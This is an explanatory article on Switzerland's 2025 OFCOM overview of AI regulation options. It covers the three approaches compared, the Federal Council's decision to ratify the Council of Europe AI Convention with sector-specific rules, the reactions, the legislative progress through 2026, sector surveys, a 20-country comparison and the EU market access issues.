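# Switzerland's 2025 government report on options for regulating artificial intelligence

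## How the report was commissioned and prepared

*Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) is a 37-page study by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) of how Switzerland could regulate artificial intelligence (AI). OFCOM addressed it to the Federal Council, the Swiss government, on 12 February 2025. Its German name, *Auslegeordnung*, roughly means a laying-out of the options. Switzerland had no general AI law at the time, and it still had none in October 2026, according to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government had committed in its legislative plan for 2023 to 2027 to settle its basic approach in the first half of that period, and it wanted the overview as the basis for that decision. OFCOM compared three approaches. On the day the overview appeared, the government chose to ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty and to keep regulating AI in particular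 sectors such as healthcare and transport, as it announced in *AI regulation* (2025).

The Federal Council has seven members and is the country's highest executive authority under the Federal Assembly's *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997). Each member heads a department, the Swiss equivalent of a ministry. Albert Rösti heads the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC). OFCOM, which is unrelated to the British regulator Ofcom, is one of DETEC's offices.

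### From the 2019 report to a new mandate

The government had examined the question once before. In autumn 2018 the economics department, acting for the Federal Council, set up a working group on AI with members from across the administration, including officials from OFCOM and the Federal Office of Justice. The State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SBFI in German) chaired it. The group reported in December 2019 in SBFI's *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Challenges of artificial intelligence"). The group reviewed 17 policy areas and concluded that the general legal framework was in principle suitable for AI.

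The group based its argument on technology neutrality. Most Swiss legal rules do not name a particular technique, so they apply to AI as to anything else. Unlawful discrimination, for example, stays unlawful when it results from a program's output. But the group noted that with some AI methods nobody can trace how a result came about, and that making a system easier to trace tends to make it perform worse. How much this matters depends on the use. An untraceable music recommendation does no harm, but an untraceable estimate of a suspect's risk of reoffending restricts that person's basic rights. The group also pointed to the revision of the Data Protection Act then under way, which would let people affected by an automated decision demand that a human review it. It warned that fast technical change could soon overturn its overall assessment.

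Two things followed. Swiss policy settled into a pattern in which the office responsible for each sector takes whatever AI measures that sector needs. And in November 2020 the government adopted the guidelines that the group had recommended, which appeared in English as the Federal Council's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence for the Confederation* (2021). The seven guidelines deal with:

- putting people first
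- good conditions for developing and using AI
- transparency, traceability and explainability
- accountability
- safety
- an active Swiss part in international governance
- the involvement of all relevant stakeholders

Under the guidelines, applications likely to affect fundamental rights should undergo an impact assessment and continuous monitoring, and nobody may delegate responsibility to a machine. The guidelines apply to federal agencies and to outside bodies that carry out federal tasks, not to companies in general.

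The guidelines seem to have had a modest practical effect. OFCOM's *AI* (2025), a note on the first evaluation, reports that they needed no change in autumn 2022. When OFCOM surveyed the administration again in spring 2024, just over a third of respondents wanted adjustments, mostly more detail, and OFCOM conceded that such general wording had little influence on the design of specific projects.

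By then, ChatGPT and similar programs had brought AI to the general public. OFCOM noted in its 2024 survey of federal offices, *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, that nearly every party in parliament was interested in the subject. In November 2023 Rösti attended the first global summit on AI safety, in the United Kingdom, and then told the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* that Switzerland needed AI regulation. He thought Switzerland could adopt EU rules but did not want to hinder innovation, and he promised the government a report by mid-2024, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland needs AI regulation, says communications minister*.

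In *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), the legal analysis behind the overview, the Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) gave two reasons for re-examining the 2019 finding. Public bodies and companies were using AI in increasingly varied fields, and two international texts had appeared since 2019.

### The AI Convention and the AI Act

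The first of these texts is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the AI Convention). It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and includes Switzerland. Fifty-seven countries, including all the G7 states, negotiated it. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September. A state that signs it is not bound until it also ratifies it. The Convention aims to keep the use of AI within existing standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. Its provisions apply directly to public authorities. Each state must also address the risks from private actors, but has considerable freedom in how it does so. The Convention itself bans no AI applications and does not cover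 national defence. The Federal Office of Justice concluded that it addresses states and that individuals generally could not rely on it directly in a Swiss court.

The AI Act is a regulation of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in force since 1 August 2024. It applies directly in the member states, to public and private actors alike. It does not bind Switzerland, but it does reach Swiss companies that put AI systems on the EU market, or whose systems produce results that someone uses in the EU. It is mostly product-safety law. It aims at safe AI products that can move freely within the EU market, protects fundamental rights for the most part indirectly, and gives individuals few rights of their own. Duties depend on the risk that a system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, and OFCOM set out four levels:

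- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act prohibits these systems, with some exceptions. An example is social scoring, which classifies people by their social behaviour.
- **High risk:** providers must meet strict requirements before they sell the system, among them risk assessment, good data quality and detailed documentation.
- **Limited risk:** transparency duties apply.
- **Minimal or no risk:** there are no duties, though companies may adopt voluntary codes.

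General-purpose models, which can handle many different tasks, fall under separate rules.

### The terms of the mandate

The Federal Council (2023) ordered the overview on 22 November 2023, before the AI Act and the AI Convention were final. It expected both texts to be final by spring 2024 and wanted the overview by the end of that year. The analysis was to start from existing Swiss law and find approaches compatible with both texts. It was to examine legal requirements, with particular attention to fundamental rights, consider technical standards, and assess how each approach would affect public finances and institutions. The government also wanted to know what individual sectors were already doing.

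OFCOM described the task as "open with regard to outcome". That is largely fair, because the task required compatibility with both texts, not adoption, so Switzerland could in principle stay outside them. But the government said in 2023 that it wanted a basis for ordering "an AI regulatory proposal in 2025", which suggests that it expected some legislation to follow. The Federal Office of Justice paraphrased this more carefully, as a *possible* proposal.

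### Who wrote what

OFCOM and the Europe Division of the foreign ministry led work on the overview through a standing coordination group on EU digital policy, to which about 25 federal agencies belong. A core team within the group steered the work. It consisted of OFCOM, the Federal Office of Justice, and the foreign ministry's Europe Division and Directorate of International Law. OFCOM also served as the secretariat.

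The report draws on three supporting studies: a legal analysis, a comparison of 20 countries and a survey of federal offices. The Federal Office of Justice led the 184-page legal analysis and wrote most of it. The Directorate of International Law contributed to the parts on international instruments and on technical standards. OFCOM contributed to the parts on the content of the AI Act and its implications for Swiss-EU trade, and the Swiss intellectual property institute contributed to the part on copyright and patents. OFCOM also compiled the country comparison, with support from the foreign ministry, and ran the survey itself.

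Thomas Schneider, a vice-director of OFCOM, had chaired the committee that drafted the AI Convention since April 2022, according to a Swiss government release reposted by IEU Monitoring (2022). The Swiss delegation to the committee came from OFCOM, the Directorate of International Law and the Federal Office of Justice. Three of the four members of the core team had therefore helped to negotiate the treaty whose ratification they were now assessing. They knew the text well and had some reason to want it to succeed. This is not evidence of bias, and the legal analysis openly identifies where ratification would require new law.

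Rösti headed the department that received the commission, but he did not write the overview. On 11 September 2024 he hosted experts from business, academia and civil society at a session of the Digital Switzerland advisory board, a forum in which members of the government discuss digital policy with outsiders. OFCOM's *Digital Switzerland advisory committee* (2024) reports that Rösti chaired the session and that Federal Chancellor Viktor Rossi attended. According to the full OFCOM release, which save.ch reposted as *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board*, Rösti asked for an approach that upholds democracy and the rule of law while promoting innovation and growth. The participants stressed transparency, legal certainty, fundamental rights and economic freedom. No one seems to have objected to these aims, perhaps because the discussion was general.

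OFCOM consulted more widely over the year. It gave regular updates and took comments through the Plateforme Tripartite, an open discussion forum. It discussed AI regulation with the government's Economic Policy Commission in May, and the subject took up much of the Swiss Internet Governance Forum on 5 June. On 26 September federal officials met representatives of the cantonal governments. The expert meeting and the talks with the cantons took place after the Federal Office of Justice had closed its analysis on 31 August, so they could influence the overview but not the legal findings on which it was based.

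### Definition, objectives and limits

OFCOM used the Convention's definition of AI, which is almost identical to the one the OECD adopted in November 2023. Under this definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce a result, for example a forecast, a text or image, a suggestion or a decision, which can affect physical or virtual surroundings. Systems differ in how autonomously they work and how much they adapt once in use. OFCOM uses the term "AI application" for the use of one or more such systems in a specific context.

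The 2019 working group had avoided defining AI and instead listed typical features, such as the ability to act largely autonomously. The new definition did not apply to all the supporting work, since OFCOM let each respondent in its survey of federal offices decide what counted as AI.

OFCOM then set three objectives against which to judge any Swiss rules:

1. **Innovation.** Rules should strengthen Switzerland as a place to innovate, leave companies and researchers room to develop, and secure their access to markets.
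2. **Fundamental rights.** Protection should keep pace with the technology.
3. **Public trust.** People should be able to rely on AI systems, and decisions that involve AI should be transparent, traceable and explainable.

OFCOM calls the objectives complementary, and to some extent they are. A secure legal framework may well make people more willing to use AI, and a survey that OFCOM cites found rather low public trust in the state's ability to regulate it. But the second objective expressly includes economic freedom. It therefore covers both a company's freedom to do business and a job applicant's protection from a discriminatory program, without setting a priority between them when they conflict. The overview also adopts principles that the Federal Council had applied to earlier technologies such as blockchain. Under these principles, the existing legal framework should change only where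 gaps or obstacles appear, rules should be technology-neutral wherever possible, and the state should intervene in the market only where this makes it more efficient. The principles favour small adjustments over a new code before any comparison of approaches begins.

The overview covers developments up to autumn 2024. The legal analysis stops at 31 August 2024, when the AI Act had been in force for a month and no state had yet signed the Convention. Time was also short, and the Federal Office of Justice wrote that it had concentrated on the main legal challenges and could not always clearly determine whether legislation was necessary. OFCOM only sketched the three approaches and left the detail to later work.

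The overview covers only legal and regulatory questions, and leaves out education, infrastructure, security and sustainability. It also leaves out cantonal and communal law, which is a sizeable omission because the cantons run most schools and police forces, both likely users of AI. If Switzerland ratified the Convention, the cantons would have to implement it within their own areas of responsibility, but neither the overview nor the legal analysis examines how much of their law would need to change.

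## The three approaches and the Federal Council's choice

OFCOM arranged its three approaches so that each includes the one before it. The first continues the work federal offices already do in each sector. The second adds ratification of the AI Convention, and the third adds product rules modelled on the AI Act. This arrangement leaves out some combinations, such as EU-style product rules without the convention.

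### Continuing sector by sector

Under the first approach, the authority responsible for each field would keep amending its own rules as needs arose. The Federal Council would not ratify the Convention, and for the time being it would propose no new general rules and would watch developments. A new rule for a field might bind a public agency, companies in the field, or both, and could be an internal guideline, an ordinance or a law. OFCOM could not say in advance which offices would act. Some were already changing their rules, others (in finance and energy, for example) were considering it, and the rest had not yet seen a need.

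The name "sectoral" is slightly narrow, since the approach also allows selective changes to general laws such as the Data Protection Act. It does exclude a coordinated federal response to problems that arise in many fields at once.

The argument for regulating AI sector by sector is that AI works very differently in different settings. A program that reads medical scans and one that balances a power grid raise few of the same questions, and the authority that knows the field is probably best placed to write the rule. OFCOM called sector-level adjustments indispensable for this reason. The approach also keeps regulation light, gives business wide leeway and probably needs no new institutions. Waiting also had some merit, because EU states still had open questions about how to apply the AI Act.

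OFCOM nevertheless concluded that its objectives would be "difficult to meet" in this way. Its main example was transparency, because every office whose field uses AI for decisions has to work out what the people affected should be told, and without coordination each would do so alone. OFCOM expected divergent solutions that would be hard to apply, additional legislative work, and gaps that could leave fundamental rights without adequate or timely protection. This argument is persuasive on two of the three objectives, fundamental rights and public trust, but weaker on innovation. OFCOM counts light regulation as an advantage for business in its closing assessment, and only its earlier remarks on contradictory rules and legal uncertainty suggest that companies might suffer as well.

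### Ratifying the AI Convention

OFCOM argued that going further and ratifying the Convention would bring Swiss protection into line with an international standard and show the public that the government takes the risks seriously. Ratification would also be consistent with the harmonised legal framework Switzerland had sought in the negotiations. OFCOM said it would help Switzerland as a reliable partner in the AI trade too, but gave little detail on how a human rights treaty would do so.

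The more practical argument is that ratification would lead federal offices to settle common questions together, which should save time and reduce contradictions. To ratify the treaty, Switzerland would have to legislate on transparency, risk and impact assessments, and oversight. OFCOM thought this would require cross-sectoral measures even if Switzerland implemented the treaty modestly. It also ruled out leaving the private sector entirely to self-regulation, but left open whether the new provisions belonged in existing laws or in a new one.

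Because the Convention gives states so much discretion, OFCOM described two versions. In the minimum version, most of the new duties fall on the state. The treaty would apply to private actors only where fundamental rights have an effect between private parties, as the right to equal pay does between employer and employee. A public register could list the AI systems that the state uses. The Data Protection Act already requires that people be told when a decision about them is fully automated, and lawmakers could extend this to partly automated decisions. Public bodies and a limited group of private actors could be required to assess risks and impacts, and the law would describe this duty in less detail.

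Existing authorities, including the financial supervisor FINMA, the data protection commissioner and the telecommunications commission, would supervise all this. They could investigate, but the new rules might not let them issue binding decisions or impose sanctions. They would keep their existing powers. An existing federal office, or a network of several, would coordinate the work.

In the more extensive version, companies would have duties similar but not necessarily identical to the state's. They too might have to enter their AI systems in a public register. Swiss law now offers only piecemeal protection against discrimination by private actors, and lawmakers could strengthen it. More companies would have to assess risks, and in greater detail, and an authority might have to confirm the results. Supervisors could gain the power to make binding decisions and impose sanctions, and the government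 might create a new coordination office.

Under the minimum version, a company that uses AI to screen job applications might not have to register the program or face a regulator that could fine it under the new rules. The more extensive version might require the company to register the program, assess its effects on applicants and answer to an authority that can impose sanctions.

OFCOM assessed the two versions almost entirely in terms of rights and trust. It found that the minimum version would protect fundamental rights less comprehensively, and that efficient coordination and oversight would make the treaty's effects more tangible and strengthen trust. It briefly noted that the more extensive version could bring more requirements for businesses. But in its conclusions it did not weigh either version against the goal of innovation, which is odd because that was the first objective on its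 list.

### Adding EU-style product rules

The third approach combines ratification with a comprehensive product law for providers of AI systems and for deployers, the companies and public bodies that use them. Its risk levels and any bans would have to match those of the AI Act for the two sets of rules to be compatible. OFCOM thought a separate law would probably make sense because classification, duties and supervision are closely connected. Even Swiss systems not intended for sale in the EU would have to meet the standards, and OFCOM could not estimate how many of these there were.

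This approach would offer the most complete coverage and give Swiss companies the same conditions as their EU competitors. Exporters have to meet the EU rules anyway. But access to the EU market would become easier only if Switzerland and the EU also extended their mutual recognition agreement to AI. OFCOM's assessment was mixed, partly because regulation would become almost as dense as in an EU member state, which might somewhat curb the free development of the economy. Imports from countries that do not follow the AI Act would probably also face new barriers.

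| Approach | AI Convention | Duties for companies | Supervision | OFCOM's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Continue by sector | No ratification | Only those in sector rules and existing general laws | Existing authorities | Objectives difficult to meet; plenty of leeway for business |
| 2. Minimum version | Ratification | Lighter than the state's | Existing authorities, reduced powers | Less comprehensive protection of rights |
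| 2. More extensive version | Ratification | Similar to the state's | Possible sanctions; perhaps a new coordination office | More comprehensive protection of rights |
| 3. EU-style product rules | Ratification | Product duties by risk level as well | Treaty and product supervision, joint or separate | Simpler EU access if the recognition agreement changes; possible brake on the economy |

Some measures would be possible under any approach. One is the regulatory sandbox, which exempts pre-approved projects from part of the law so that companies and authorities can learn from them. Swiss energy law already allows sandboxes. OFCOM warned that a sandbox can give the chosen companies an unfair advantage while the project lasts, and that lawmakers may not learn enough from it to write durable rules. OFCOM also suggested supporting voluntary instruments such as industry codes of conduct, and cited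 the Swiss Press Council's AI guidelines as an example.

### The decision of 12 February 2025

OFCOM made no formal recommendation, though its assessment clearly counted against leaving things as they were. The government settled on these key points, as OFCOM summarised them:

- Switzerland will incorporate the AI Convention into its law.
- Any changes to the law will be specific to sectors as far as possible.
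- General, cross-sectoral rules will cover only central areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection.
- Non-binding measures, such as self-declaration agreements or industry solutions, will accompany the legislation.

The government combined the drafting style of approach 1 with the obligations of approach 2. It chose to ratify the Convention, but lawmakers will put new rules into sector laws where they can, and nobody expects a "Swiss AI Act". Commentators often call this a sector-based approach. According to Mondaq's *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence*, for example, the government opted for sector-specific regulation instead of a horizontal, cross-sector regime. That describes how most of the rules will be drafted, but approach 1 meant staying out of the Convention, and by OFCOM's own analysis ratification requires some rules that apply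 across sectors.

The key points do not mention either version of approach 2, but they are much closer to the minimal one. Fintech News Switzerland reported the government as saying that the framework would apply primarily to state actors. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* ("Legal aspects of AI"), a text by Burkhalter from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, describes the Convention's scope in the same way. The government plans few general rules and will apparently rely heavily on voluntary measures for companies.

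The Federal Council's decision does not yet settle on the minimum. The draft law must cover non-discrimination and supervision, which are among the areas where OFCOM's two versions differ most, and the key points leave open whether supervisors will be able to impose sanctions. Companies also cannot be subject to voluntary measures alone, because OFCOM found that pure self-regulation would not be enough.

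### Reactions

The Swiss business umbrella organisation economiesuisse welcomed the decision the same day in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* ("Good news from the Federal Council"). It argued that many Swiss laws were already "AI-ready" and that lawmakers should only fix specific gaps as they appeared. It rejected regulation modelled on the AI Act, arguing that overly strict or detailed rules could slow innovation and put Switzerland at a disadvantage against less strict countries. But it also wanted Swiss rules to be compatible with the EU's to avoid new trade barriers. These two aims are hard to satisfy together, at least for products, because an extended recognition agreement would require Swiss duties equivalent to the AI Act's in key respects.

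economiesuisse supported its reading with a sentence from the overview, in which OFCOM called Switzerland's technology-neutral law a stable foundation in principle. It did not quote the next one. There OFCOM wrote that adjustments were already necessary and that current rules could not satisfactorily meet the three objectives. In a later article, economiesuisse again called the government's reliance on a principle-based framework sensible. The article also relates that the chatbot Grok 3, when asked for the ideal Swiss regulation, recommended something flexible, principle-based and innovation-friendly, which is more or less what economiesuisse already wanted.

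The civil society organisation AlgorithmWatch had pressed for more before the decision. Its Swiss branch had gathered a broad coalition behind an appeal to the government about discrimination by AI, and OFCOM cited the appeal as one sign of growing calls for clearer law. In November 2024 AlgorithmWatch CH (2024) asked for legislation alongside other measures, within a framework that would prevent harm and promote responsible supply chains, sustainable AI development and a fair market. Müller and Pannatier's *Which AI do we want?* sets out the organisation's position for the government and parliament from the perspective of fundamental rights, democracy and sustainability.

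The February decision met the demand for legislation in principle but did little for the wider economic and environmental aims, which the overview had mostly left aside. Angela Müller, head of AlgorithmWatch CH, has since attributed Switzerland's slowness to intensive lobbying, according to Heimann's *KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt* ("AI is not an unstoppable force of nature").

The left complained most sharply about the timetable. The Alternative List, a Zurich party, expected AI rules only around 2028 and demanded them sooner, including at cantonal and communal level. Its *Mehr Mut bei der Regulation von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) ("More courage in regulating artificial intelligence") also called for rules that put people, not the economy, at the centre. Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* similarly describes the decision as a strategy that promotes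 business first and leaves protective rules for later. This was fair about the timing, but ratification commits Switzerland to pass such rules at some point, so the government had postponed protection without rejecting it.

In a parliamentary question published by datenrecht.ch as *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*, Marti, a member of parliament, challenged the treaty itself. Marti wrote that the Convention in its minimum implementation binds only state actors. This overstates the case, since OFCOM expected even the minimum version to bring some duties for private actors. Marti also asked the government about an accusation, made by civil society groups in the magazine *Republik*, that the negotiators had weakened the Convention under American pressure and with Swiss help. The accusation is awkward for the administration because an OFCOM vice-director had chaired the negotiations. It also bears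 on the Swiss choice, since the minimum version is possible only because the treaty gives states so much freedom in how they regulate private actors.

### From signature to draft law

Switzerland signed the Convention on 27 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council signed Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Before Switzerland can ratify it, the government has to consult cantons, parties and associations on the draft law and then send a proposal to parliament. Voters can demand a referendum on the result.

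The justice department leads the legislative work, and its Federal Office of Justice is writing the draft. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, OFCOM is responsible for the non-binding measures, and the foreign ministry's Directorate of International Law helps coordinate the two. On 27 October 2025 the Federal Office of Justice held a workshop on implementing the treaty. It sent participants a 39-page booklet, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), to prepare them for discussions in thematic groups.

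A draft was originally due to be ready for consultation by the end of 2026. On 28 October 2026 the government took note of the progress, and OFCOM gave spring 2027 as the new date for the consultation. The draft, still in preparation at that point, will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. OFCOM's February 2025 list of main topics did not include risk assessment, but adding it is probably not a change of course, because the Convention requires such assessments. The government still intended to make changes sector-specific where possible, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* ("Federal government shows interim state of AI regulation").

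The delay is only a few months, but it makes the Alternative List's estimate of 2028 look optimistic, because parliament cannot start on the bill until the consultation ends and the government revises the text.

OFCOM had more to show on the non-binding side. It published two documents with the October announcement:

- **A report on sector measures.** OFCOM surveyed all federal agencies and compiled their current and planned measures in fields such as transport, energy, health and the media.
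- **A guide to writing an AI code of conduct.** Associations and companies can use it to draw up voluntary commitments. It offers ready-made text at three levels of detail and suggests a procedure for agreeing on a code.

Neither document imposes any obligations. The government had also asked for a plan by the end of 2026 for implementing the non-binding measures, including industry standards and sector dialogues. In October, OFCOM still described that plan as yet to be drawn up. Twenty months after the decision, companies had a template for voluntary commitments, but the government had not published the binding rules that would show how far it intended to regulate AI.

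### Pressure from parliament

During 2026 the debate widened from Swiss law to international rules, largely because Switzerland will host a global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Rösti set the government's tone in July when he said that international governance of AI was good if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). By early October, however, members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, from every parliamentary group wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks, according to Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* ("Federal Councillor Rösti wants weak AI regulation").

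Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, turned this demand into a motion with 14 co-signatories during the autumn session. A motion obliges the government to act if both chambers pass it. Hers would instruct the government to use the summit to start work on an ambitious, legally binding agreement to control severe risks from especially powerful AI. The government opposed the motion in November, although it shared part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) ("Federal Council rejects first motion on the AI summit"). The motion would not replace the AI Convention, since de Ventura is concerned with the dangers of the most capable systems, not AI in general.

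In late November, a journalist from the news site watson asked Justice Minister Beat Jans, whose department is preparing the draft law, whether the government was sleeping through AI regulation (Knuchel, 2026, *Ich bin offen für Alternativen zu den Bilateralen* ["I am open to alternatives to the bilateral agreements"]).

Some members of parliament don't want stricter rules to come first. Nearly 30 members of the two chambers have formed a group to promote both good conditions for innovation and the responsible use of AI (ICTjournal, *Un nouveau groupe parlementaire veut renforcer la place suisse de l'IA* ["A new parliamentary group wants to strengthen Switzerland as an AI location"], 2026). The group planned to begin its work in the winter session of 2026, a few months before the consultation on the draft law.

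## Sector rules, common rules or EU-style rules

OFCOM based part of its case against leaving each field to its own authority on a survey of federal offices. In March 2024 it sent 66 of them an online questionnaire, and 41 answered. OFCOM reported in the English overview that a majority found a purely sectoral approach insufficient, and that 80% of respondents thought an overarching approach "does not seem out of place", which is very mild support.

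The German-language study of the survey is more strongly worded. In it, BAKOM (OFCOM's German abbreviation) wrote that 80% considered a purely sectoral approach inadequate and a cross-sectoral one sensible. The questionnaire supports this wording. Offices had to say whether they saw a basic need for cross-sectoral AI regulation, and they had only two possible answers: yes, the sectoral approach alone is insufficient, or no, it is enough. The "majority" and the 80% are therefore almost certainly the same offices, and they chose the first answer.

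The 80 per cent figure represents about 33 of the 41 offices that replied, or half of the 66 that OFCOM asked. The result is clear among those who replied, but they were hardly a neutral sample. They included two of OFCOM's own divisions and the Federal Office of Justice, which wrote most of the legal analysis. The federal units for combating racism and for the equality of people with disabilities did not reply, and they might well have wanted common rules against discrimination. It is hard to say which way the missing replies skew the figure.

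A "yes" could also mean anything from support for one shared rule on transparency to support for a Swiss copy of the AI Act. The survey is evidence against approach 1, but it doesn't help in choosing between ratifying the AI Convention and adding EU-style product rules. Most offices were also only beginning to think about AI.

The offices that wanted common rules explained why in a free-text field. They wanted timely rules, fewer contradictions and less duplicated work, which were largely the same reasons OFCOM later gave. They also wanted the rules to be compatible with EU law. The form did not ask the minority of offices that found the sectoral approach sufficient to explain why, so the study does not include their reasons.

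### What four sectors were doing

Offices in very different fields listed much the same concerns about transparency and traceability, data protection, discrimination and cybersecurity. They weighted these concerns differently, and some had made much more progress than others in addressing them.

Finance is the strongest case for leaving AI to the sector's own authority. Banks have long used AI to spot fraudulent card transactions. Surveys by FINMA, the financial supervisor, found that most institutions were experimenting with AI where risks are limited, while a few already ran advanced applications. FINMA expects institutions to assign clear responsibility for AI, keep it reliable, be able to explain it and treat customers equally. Since late 2023 it has held on-site inspections and supervisory talks at institutions that use AI widely or in sensitive areas, and looked more closely at uses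 such as liquidity management.

It did all this without an AI law. Swiss financial statutes are technology-neutral, so the State Secretariat for International Finance thought they already applied to AI. It was looking only for selective amendments, much as it had for blockchain.

The energy sector shows a difficulty with common rules. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy had been following AI since the end of 2022, and used the AI Act's definition to find out what power and gas companies were doing with AI. It concluded that a broad definition covers everything from a collection of algorithms to a complex model, and that any rules for the sector, or a register of its AI systems, would need a narrower one. The definition OFCOM adopted for the overview is also broad.

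The energy office was mainly concerned about false outputs, dependence on suppliers, and attacks on critical infrastructure that exploit weaknesses in AI. It knew of too few actual uses to justify regulation and suggested that a sandbox might be more suitable. The industry asked for practical guides to existing law, for instance on data protection, which is also an issue in most other sectors.

Police fingerprint identification raises more serious questions about fundamental rights. The Federal Office of Police (fedpol) stores biometric data such as fingerprints and palm prints in a system called AFIS. It planned to renew the system in 2026 and add a module for comparing faces. Investigators may compare a suspect's picture with police photographs stored in AFIS, but not with pictures from social networks or identity documents. There is no legal basis for matching faces in live surveillance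 footage.

These limits come from general law on criminal procedure, police data and data protection. The safeguards specific to AI are the rules on responsible use in fedpol's contract with the supplier. The unit that operates AFIS also holds an accreditation that sets standards for traceability and validation. These safeguards may work well, but a contract with a supplier does little for a person whom the system wrongly identifies.

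OFCOM was drafting a law to strengthen users' rights on communication platforms such as Google and YouTube. Although AI was not its main subject, the draft would limit the harmful effects of recommendation algorithms, whether intended or not, and require platforms to describe in simple terms how those algorithms work. OFCOM planned to follow the EU's Digital Services Act where that made sense. It saw no need for rules on AI in journalism, where the industry was already regulating itself.

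How much has to be explained, and to whom, already differs across the four fields. A bank has to be able to explain its system to a supervisor, a platform would have to give its users a plain description, and fedpol relies on a contract and an accreditation. OFCOM warned about this divergence, which is a reason for a common minimum standard on transparency.

Road traffic, which BAKOM singled out for its long regulatory work on AI, shows why the sector rules are still needed. Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in March 2023 to provide for automated driving outside trials. The authorities then had to work out how safe a car must be before its driver can stop watching the road, which they could not have settled through a general AI law.

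### The comparison of 20 countries

OFCOM also looked abroad. For BAKOM's *Analyse der Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz in verschiedenen Ländern und Weltregionen* (2024) ("Analysis of the regulation of artificial intelligence in various countries and world regions"), its staff collected mostly public information on 20 countries across six continents, and Swiss embassies checked it. Where a country had a specific AI instrument, they applied five criteria:

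- **Content:** what the instrument requires, and whether it is binding
- **Application:** whether it covers public bodies, companies or both
- **Scope:** whether it applies to one sector or to all
- **Status:** how far it has got
- **Governance:** who enforces it, and with what penalties

The study found that all 20 countries recognised a need to act, but that no model clearly prevailed. Six of them (Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain) are EU members under the same AI Act, so the study effectively compares 15 legal systems. Outside the EU, very few countries had binding AI rules in autumn 2024, so much of the comparison concerned plans and drafts.

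OFCOM's groupings have partly held since then:

- **By sector:** the study named the UK, Israel and China, though the overview dropped China from this list. In July 2026 China was still the most extensive example of a country that imposes AI duties through amended laws or secondary legislation, according to Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026), a benchmark by a regulatory research firm.
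- **Across sectors:** these were the EU, Brazil, Canada and South Korea. Brazil's Senate had passed a bill on 10 December 2024, which still had to go through the lower house. South Korea passed its law later that month, and it took effect in January 2026. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the government suspended parliament.
- **Voluntary for companies:** these were the United States, Japan, Singapore and Australia. Singapore still had no binding AI rules in July 2026. Australia considered laws specific to AI and rejected them, according to the University of Zurich. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it contains no penalties.

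The United States has changed most. OFCOM counted it among the few countries with binding rules because of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which bound federal agencies but not companies. OFCOM warned that Donald Trump could revoke the order, and he did so on his first day back in office. Cullen International reported that by July 2026 the federal government was discouraging state-level rules, though several states had begun to adopt their own AI laws.

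OFCOM thought that the AI Act's risk-based approach was spreading abroad, and gave Brazil and Canada as examples. Canada has since dropped the approach, but South Korea's law also sets stricter duties for high-impact systems. Foreign practice therefore gives Switzerland no strong reason to prefer one approach. The EU's law matters more than the others because so many Swiss companies sell in the EU.

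### Access to the EU market

The AI Act covers Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU, those whose systems produce results that are used there, and those that a client in the EU hires for a service connected with a high-risk system. The EU included results and services so that companies could not avoid the rules by running their systems abroad. A Zurich firm that ranks job applicants for an employer in Munich is covered even if its software runs only in Switzerland.

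Swiss legislation cannot change this. It can only help make it easier for companies to prove that they comply, and for many products that depends on the 1999 mutual recognition agreement (MRA). Under the MRA, Switzerland and the EU treat their technical rules for certain products as equivalent. A Swiss body can therefore assess conformity for both markets, and the manufacturer needs no representative in the EU. The agreement covers about two thirds of Swiss-EU trade in industrial products by value.

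The AI Act affects 12 of the MRA's 20 product sectors:

- machinery, lifts, pressure vessels and gas appliances
- protective equipment, toys and medical devices
- telecommunications terminal equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres
- motor vehicles, agricultural and forestry tractors, and cableways

In these sectors, EU law already requires an independent body to assess some products. If such a product contains AI as a safety component, or is itself an AI system, the AI Act classes it as high-risk and adds its own requirements. The MRA does not cover those requirements.

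The figure of 12 sectors out of 20 probably overstates the problem. Lifts without AI are unaffected, as are products whose manufacturers may declare conformity without an outside assessor. OFCOM did not estimate how much of the trade in these sectors involves high-risk AI.

#### One machine, two assessments

Suppose a Swiss company makes a cutting machine with a camera and AI software that stops the blade when a hand comes too close, and that this type of machine needs an independent assessment. On OFCOM's account of the rules, its route to the EU market would depend on what Switzerland and the EU do:

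1. **Before the high-risk rules apply,** a Swiss body assesses the machine once, and the company can sell it in both markets.
2. **Once they apply,** the Swiss assessment still covers the ordinary machine rules. But a body in the EU must also assess the AI component. The company has to appoint an EU representative for the AI aspects and print the importer's address on the packaging.
3. **If Switzerland copies the AI Act but the MRA stays the same,** the company has Swiss AI duties as well, and still needs the EU assessment and the representative.
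4. **If Switzerland adopts equivalent duties and the two sides extend the MRA,** a Swiss body can assess everything for both markets.

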